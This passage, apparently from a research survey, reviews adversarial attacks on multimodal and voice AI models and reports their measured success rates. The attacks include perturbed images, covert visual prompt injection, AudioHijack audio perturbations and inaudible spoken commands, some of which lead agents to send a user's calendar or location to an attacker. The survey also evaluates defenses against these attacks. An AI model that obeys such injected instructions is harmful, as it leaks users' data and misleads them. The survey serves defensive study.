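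The main test used 1,000 pairs of pictures at ε = 16/255, and the attacker made the perturbation without querying the target model. The attack succeeded on 70% of pairs with GPT-5.5, 82% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, and the attack succeeded on 61% of pairs with GPT-5.6-Sol, 76% with Claude Opus 5 and 81% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The newer models were only slightly harder to mislead, if at all. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another method, with success rates of 69% on Claude 4.6 and 77% on Claude 4.7. The attacks have changed much more than the models' resistance to them. AnyAttack, which Jia and colleagues tested for comparison, succeeded in fewer than 1% of cases on the same six commercial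 models, while their own attack averaged 75%.

These percentages depend on a generous definition of success. The target model describes both the doctored picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o scores how similar the two descriptions are. A score of 0.5 out of 1 counts as success, which roughly means the descriptions share a main subject. The average score on the August models was 0.54, so many descriptions matched only in part. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same test, which makes results easy to compare between papers but gives them the same weakness.

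In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report success rates of up to 93% on a group of three models, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying them beforehand. They cover parts of a picture, see how an open model's description changes, and concentrate the perturbation on the parts that affect it most. When they ran this test on the target model itself, the best result rose to 97%. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) cautions that such rates describe particular models and settings and don't establish that every unseen model is equally vulnerable.

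These attacks are all meant to make a model produce false content. A doctored photograph may make a chatbot describe a different scene, which could be enough to get a banned image past a moderator or to misrepresent a product. The attacker has little control over the wording, because making the image match another photograph determines what the model describes but not which sentence it writes.

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a way to gain some of that control. They aimed the perturbation at a picture of the desired sentence, written in white on black, and printed the sentence very faintly across the photograph. Together, the two changes stayed within 16/255. In one task, the model described a photograph, and the attacker wanted a recommendation such as "Search ICML website". In the other, it answered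 a question about a picture, and the attacker wanted an answer such as "None of the above". Each test used 100 images, and the scores again measure similarity to the desired text.

| Model | Recommendation: success | Recommendation: average score | False answer: success | False answer: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.34 | 82% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.25 | 58% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 0.35 | 79% | 0.79 |
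| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 0.03 | 2% | 0.02 |

Ding and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success, so a success could be a partial match. The recommendations had a 74% success rate but an average score of 0.34, so even the successful answers usually matched the target sentence only in part. For the false answers, the average score almost equalled the success rate, so nearly every success must have been a full match. The attack could therefore reliably produce a short stock answer on three of the four models, but it could not reliably produce a sentence that was out of place in a description. Both tasks were less demanding than the exact tool calls that Chen and colleagues tested.

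The attack is in effect an adversarial illusion whose false content is a written instruction, and it seems to work mainly by making the model read words that a person would hardly see. On GPT-4o, success with the recommendation fell from 74% to 22% when Ding and colleagues removed the match with the picture of the sentence, to 54% when they removed the faint lettering, and only to 70% when they removed the match with the sentence's text embedding.

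Yang and colleagues try to change the task itself. The user's question stays the same, but the perturbation makes the model act as though the user had asked something else, such as which animal is in the picture. They do this by matching both the model's output and its internal state in the middle layers, where information from the picture and the question comes together. The attack succeeded in 66% of cases on average across six open models, using perturbations computed on a different model from the one attacked. This average applies when the attacker knows the user's question in advance, and it counts only the best source model for each target. On Qwen2.5-VL the success rate was only 13% to 29%, even though they computed the perturbation on its direct predecessor, Qwen2-VL.

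## Tests on voice agents and tests of defenses

Text in an image can make a commercial model call a tool, and so can sound. Attacks on voice agents use either computed perturbations in a recording or ordinary speech that people nearby can't hear or don't understand.

### Perturbed recordings

The 2023 demonstrations included only two audio dialogs. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into an attack called AudioHijack and measured how often it works. The attacker alters a recording, such as a meeting or a piece of music, that someone else will give to a voice model, but doesn't know what that person will ask. As in 2023, the alteration makes the model write the attacker's instruction into its answer and then act on it.

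AudioHijack extends the earlier method in three ways. First, it handles models that convert sound into codes from a fixed list. This step blocks gradients, so the attack replaces it with a smooth approximation. Second, it optimizes each recording over many possible requests and pushes the model to give the recording more weight than the request. Third, it shapes the perturbation like a room's echo, which listeners notice less than added hiss.

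Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models with white-box access and tested each doctored recording on 100 requests that they hadn't used to make it. Average success ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on what the attacker wanted the model to produce, such as a refusal, a false claim or a malicious link. The attack worked less often on SpeechGPT, with success rates of 15% to 42%. SpeechGPT has only 1,000 codes for sound, while two similar models have more than 16,000, which probably leaves the attacker fewer useful changes to make.

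Three of the models could call tools. The attack made them search the web or download a file in 78% to 100% of attempts. A harder task, reading the user's calendar and emailing it to the attacker, succeeded in 95% of attempts on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

The evidence on stealth is weaker. The perturbation scored better than simpler ones on standard measures of audio quality. Speech reached 3.16 on a scale with a maximum of 4.5, compared with 2.23 for the best alternative. But the scores were computed rather than given by listeners. Chen and colleagues also compared each doctored recording with a version of the original that already had an echo, so the scores exclude the echo's effect on quality.

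They then tried the recordings on three commercial voice models, one on Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral. They used only recordings that had already worked on their own copies of the open models, as a real attacker could. The table gives the success rates.

| Attacker's aim | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
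| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Give a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Take on another identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two services run models with close open counterparts, so the attacker had nearly white-box access. Voxtral Small is a more informative test because the attacker had only gray-box access. It has the same audio encoder as the model that Chen and colleagues attacked, but a different language model. Tool misuse still succeeded in 41% of attempts on Voxtral Small. By contrast, perturbed images rarely produced the right tool call in *Repeat-After-Me*, which tested commercial models whose components are secret. A public encoder seems to give an attacker a large advantage.

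### Speech hidden under the user's voice

An attacker near the device needs no access to the model. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played spoken commands while the user was talking. They hid the commands in ten ways, which fall into three groups: moving the speech to frequencies that people can barely hear or can't hear, distorting it until it sounds like noise, and making it hard to follow, for example by using a foreign language.

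One study created 2,160 audio samples and tested 11 agents in a sandbox, where tool calls had no real effect. The agents followed the hidden command in 49.4% of cases on average, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 69.1%. These averages combine strong and weak methods. Across all agents, whispered commands succeeded in 6% of cases and ultrasonic ones in 82%, so an attacker who picks the best method would do much better than the average.

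Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, at 27%, but it was not necessarily the most secure agent. When there was no attack, it carried out only 42% of ordinary instructions, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some attacks may therefore have failed because the model often misses spoken instructions, whoever gives them.

In physical tests, average success fell from 69% when the attacker's loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. Liu and colleagues also tested a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers from their own laboratory. The volunteers asked for the weather and a travel route while hidden commands played. Inaudible commands triggered the attacker's action in about 60% of trials, and few volunteers noticed them. Volunteers often noticed distorted commands, and they might hear commands in a dialect or foreign language without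 understanding them. In a separate demonstration, the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker. The inaudible attack required laboratory equipment, and results from one phone may not carry over to others.

### Cleaning the input

Most proposed defenses against perturbations try to damage the perturbation before the encoder processes the file. The simplest is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that viewers hardly notice. It cut the success rate of adversarial illusions from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. Zhang and colleagues then made an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense, by including an approximation of JPEG in the optimization. After compression, the new illusions still succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

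For self-interpreting images, the group tested three defenses: JPEG compression, random noise and DiffPure, which adds noise and then uses an image generator to remove it. They also tried a stronger attack that puts visible patches on the image. The table shows the share of MiniGPT-4's answers that were positive when the attacker wanted a positive slant. With clean images, 18% of answers were positive.

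| Defense | Original perturbation | Visible patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| JPEG | 23% | 52% |
| Random noise | 66% | 55% |
| DiffPure | 23% | 25% |

JPEG compression brought the rate under the original attack close to the clean rate but did almost nothing against the patches. Zhang and colleagues write that random noise worked about as well as JPEG, but this contradicts their own figures, in which the share of positive answers rose to 66%. DiffPure worked best, though it may distort images unlike those its generator was trained on. The patches also have a disadvantage for the attacker, because users can see them. Zhang and colleagues left a stealthy attack that survives these defenses as an open problem.

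Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, also clean pictures with a generative model. Their preferred version compresses a picture and reconstructs it ten times with random variation. The downstream program processes all ten reconstructions, and the defense keeps the most common result. They tested it on Zhang and colleagues' illusions, again by generating images from ImageBind embeddings. A classifier recognized the attacker's label in 62% of the generated images without the defense and 0% with it.

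Plain JPEG compression also reached 0% on these illusions, which were not adapted to any defense. But purification recovered the true content more often, with the classifier finding the correct label in 43% of cases, compared with 25% after JPEG. With no defense, the classifier labeled 42% of unaltered pictures correctly, so purification restored essentially all of the lost accuracy.

Akbarian and colleagues also ran the attack through the purifier, and no attempt succeeded within 3,000 steps. Most of the doctored pictures ended with a cosine similarity to the target below 0.19, whereas attacks without the purifier generally passed 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps. These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Akbarian and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the purifier disrupting the gradients, and an attacker may find a way around that, as Zhang and colleagues did with JPEG. The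 3,000-step limit was also fairly low, given that Zhang and colleagues used 7,500 steps to make illusions with no defense.

### Detecting an attack

A system can also try to detect and reject doctored files. One method compares a picture's embedding with those of slightly altered copies, such as flipped, blurred or compressed ones. These changes barely affect the embedding of an ordinary photograph, but they tend to weaken the effect of a perturbation. On ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its copies was 0.88 for clean pictures and 0.37 for illusions. For illusions adapted to JPEG it was 0.78, close enough to the clean value that the two groups overlap, although Zhang and colleagues had not designed those illusions to pass this check. The method was also weak against self-interpreting images on LLaVA, where clean pictures averaged 0.45 and doctored ones 0.40.

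AudioHijack draws the model's attention to the recording, so Chen and colleagues trained a detector on how the model internally divides its attention between the recording and the user's request. The detector caught 93% of doctored recordings, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were doctored. When the attacker shifted the model's attention less strongly, the detector caught only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

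A guard model is a second model that inspects each input before the main one acts on it. Li and Li (2026), in *MPIDetector*, tested guard models on 500 screenshots of web pages with perturbed pixels. When told to look for unusual pixel patterns separately from the page's content, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 99.8% of the screenshots, Doubao-seed-1.6-flash 83% and Qwen3-VL-32B 67%. With more general instructions, these rates fell to 66%, 12% and 10%.

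None of the guards raised a false alarm on 500 harmless pictures, but most of those pictures probably came from a collection of yoga photographs, so the result gives little idea of how often a guard would block ordinary web pages. Li and Li did not test images optimized to evade the guard. The guard is itself a multimodal model, so it may be vulnerable to the same kind of perturbation.

Liu and colleagues built a defense against speech played over the user's voice. It separates the voices in a recording and blocks the input if a second speaker appears to be giving a command. Across the 11 agents, this cut the success rate of high-frequency commands from 71% to 2%. The rate fell less for ultrasonic commands (from 82% to 34%) and foreign-language commands (from 72% to 29%). False alarms were rare on streets and buses, at 1% or less, but reached 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting, where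 other people talk for legitimate reasons.

Liu and colleagues tested the defense only on hidden speech, not on computed perturbations. The defense would probably miss AudioHijack, which adds no second voice. They also did not test it against an attacker who replays or clones the user's voice.

### Making the model itself resistant

Certified robustness would replace this contest between attack and defense with a mathematical guarantee. For an encoder $\theta$, the guarantee would be that small changes to the input can cause only small changes to the embedding:

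$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{distance}\big(\theta(x'), \theta(x)\big) \le \gamma$$

The difficulty is choosing ε. Zhang and colleagues give two examples of altered pictures, one on each side of a bound of 0.3 (about 77 steps on the usual scale of 255). The first exceeds the bound but still looks like the original, so its embedding should stay close. The second is within the bound but shows something visibly different, so its embedding should move. A smaller ε leaves the first picture unprotected, and a larger one forces the encoder to treat the second as the same as the original.

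The problem arises because ε does not depend on what the changes depict. Brightening a photograph can change every pixel a lot without altering its subject, but writing a faint word across it may alter its meaning while changing a few pixels slightly.

Adversarial training offers no guarantee but is easier to apply. Developers add perturbed pictures to the training data and teach the encoder to match them with their true content. Earlier research found that this lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, even in simple image classification. Zhang and colleagues expect a significant loss for shared embeddings, where some kinds of input have little training data, but they did not measure it.

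Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, trained models to ignore injected instructions with a method called ERASE. The original model receives a file with the injected part blanked out, while the model in training receives the full file. Training then reduces the difference between their predictions for each next token:

$$\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid \text{blanked file}) \;\|\; p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid \text{attacked file})\big)$$

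KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they are identical. The model being trained thus learns to answer as though the injection were absent, and it needs no blanking after training.

On the benchmark, the trained models never followed the injected instruction in images, audio or video. The smaller of the two, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, correctly answered 60.1% of questions about attacked recordings, compared with 25.9% before training and 60.6% on clean recordings. An earlier defense, ARGUS, also blocked nearly all the attacks but left accuracy at 33.1%. With ARGUS, removing the injection still changed the model's predictions almost as much as it did with no defense, so a defense can stop a model from obeying an instruction without stopping the instruction from affecting its answers.

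The attacks in this test were fairly weak. Even without a defense, the smaller model followed them at least partly in only 5% of cases with images, 18% with audio and 29% with video. People could also read or hear all of them, since each was a block of text beside a picture, a spoken command, or a clip of text in a video. Hong and colleagues did not test perturbations or adaptive attacks. A perturbation usually covers the whole file, so there is no separate region to blank out.

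### What follows for system design

Several common safeguards work poorly against these attacks. A filter that screens text for suspicious instructions misses instructions hidden in a perturbation, because the perturbation contains no text. Disconnecting a model from the web and email doesn't help if the user uploads the malicious file, as in the 2023 demonstrations.

Checking the model's answers catches only the more obvious attacks. When Chen and colleagues had Voxtral-Mini compare its answers with the user's request, it flagged 28% of hijacked answers and 4% of normal ones. It missed nearly all the refusals and claims to hear nothing, which look like ordinary failures. Answers about self-interpreting images would probably be even harder to catch, since nearly all of them are relevant to the question.

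A more general approach is to let the model use what images and sounds contain as information but never as instructions. This addresses the confusion between data and instructions that Greshake and colleagues identified, and gives developers a clear behavior to train for. It should help most with readable text and audible speech, where the model can recognize that an instruction came from the file.

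The rule is harder to apply to perturbations. In dialog poisoning and AudioHijack, the instruction appears in the model's own answer, so the rule would also have to cover the model's earlier answers. Stating the rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. A warning about injections, with examples, lowered AudioHijack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most of the attacker's aims. With voice assistants, the user's instructions also arrive as sound, so the rule has to distinguish between speakers. The speaker-separation defense struggled to do this in meetings.

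Developers can also limit what a model may do after it has processed an untrusted file. In one design, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second reads the file but cannot call tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and refuses any action outside it. If a doctored invoice causes the second model to output an instruction to email the user's calendar to a stranger, the software doesn't send the email because the plan contains no such step. An advantage of this design is that it doesn't depend on detecting the perturbation. A simpler version asks the user to confirm risky actions, roughly as Voxtral-Mini did when it asked before sending email.

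Such limits have gaps. If the user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the payment is part of the plan, but a doctored image could still change the account number. Some tasks can't be planned in advance because the next step depends on what the file contains. Users who are often asked for confirmation may also approve requests without reading them.

Slanted answers are the hardest case for both approaches. In the earlier example of the falling share price, the chart contains no readable instruction for the model to reject. The chatbot also calls no tool that software could block; it only gives a plausible answer that leads the user to buy the shares.
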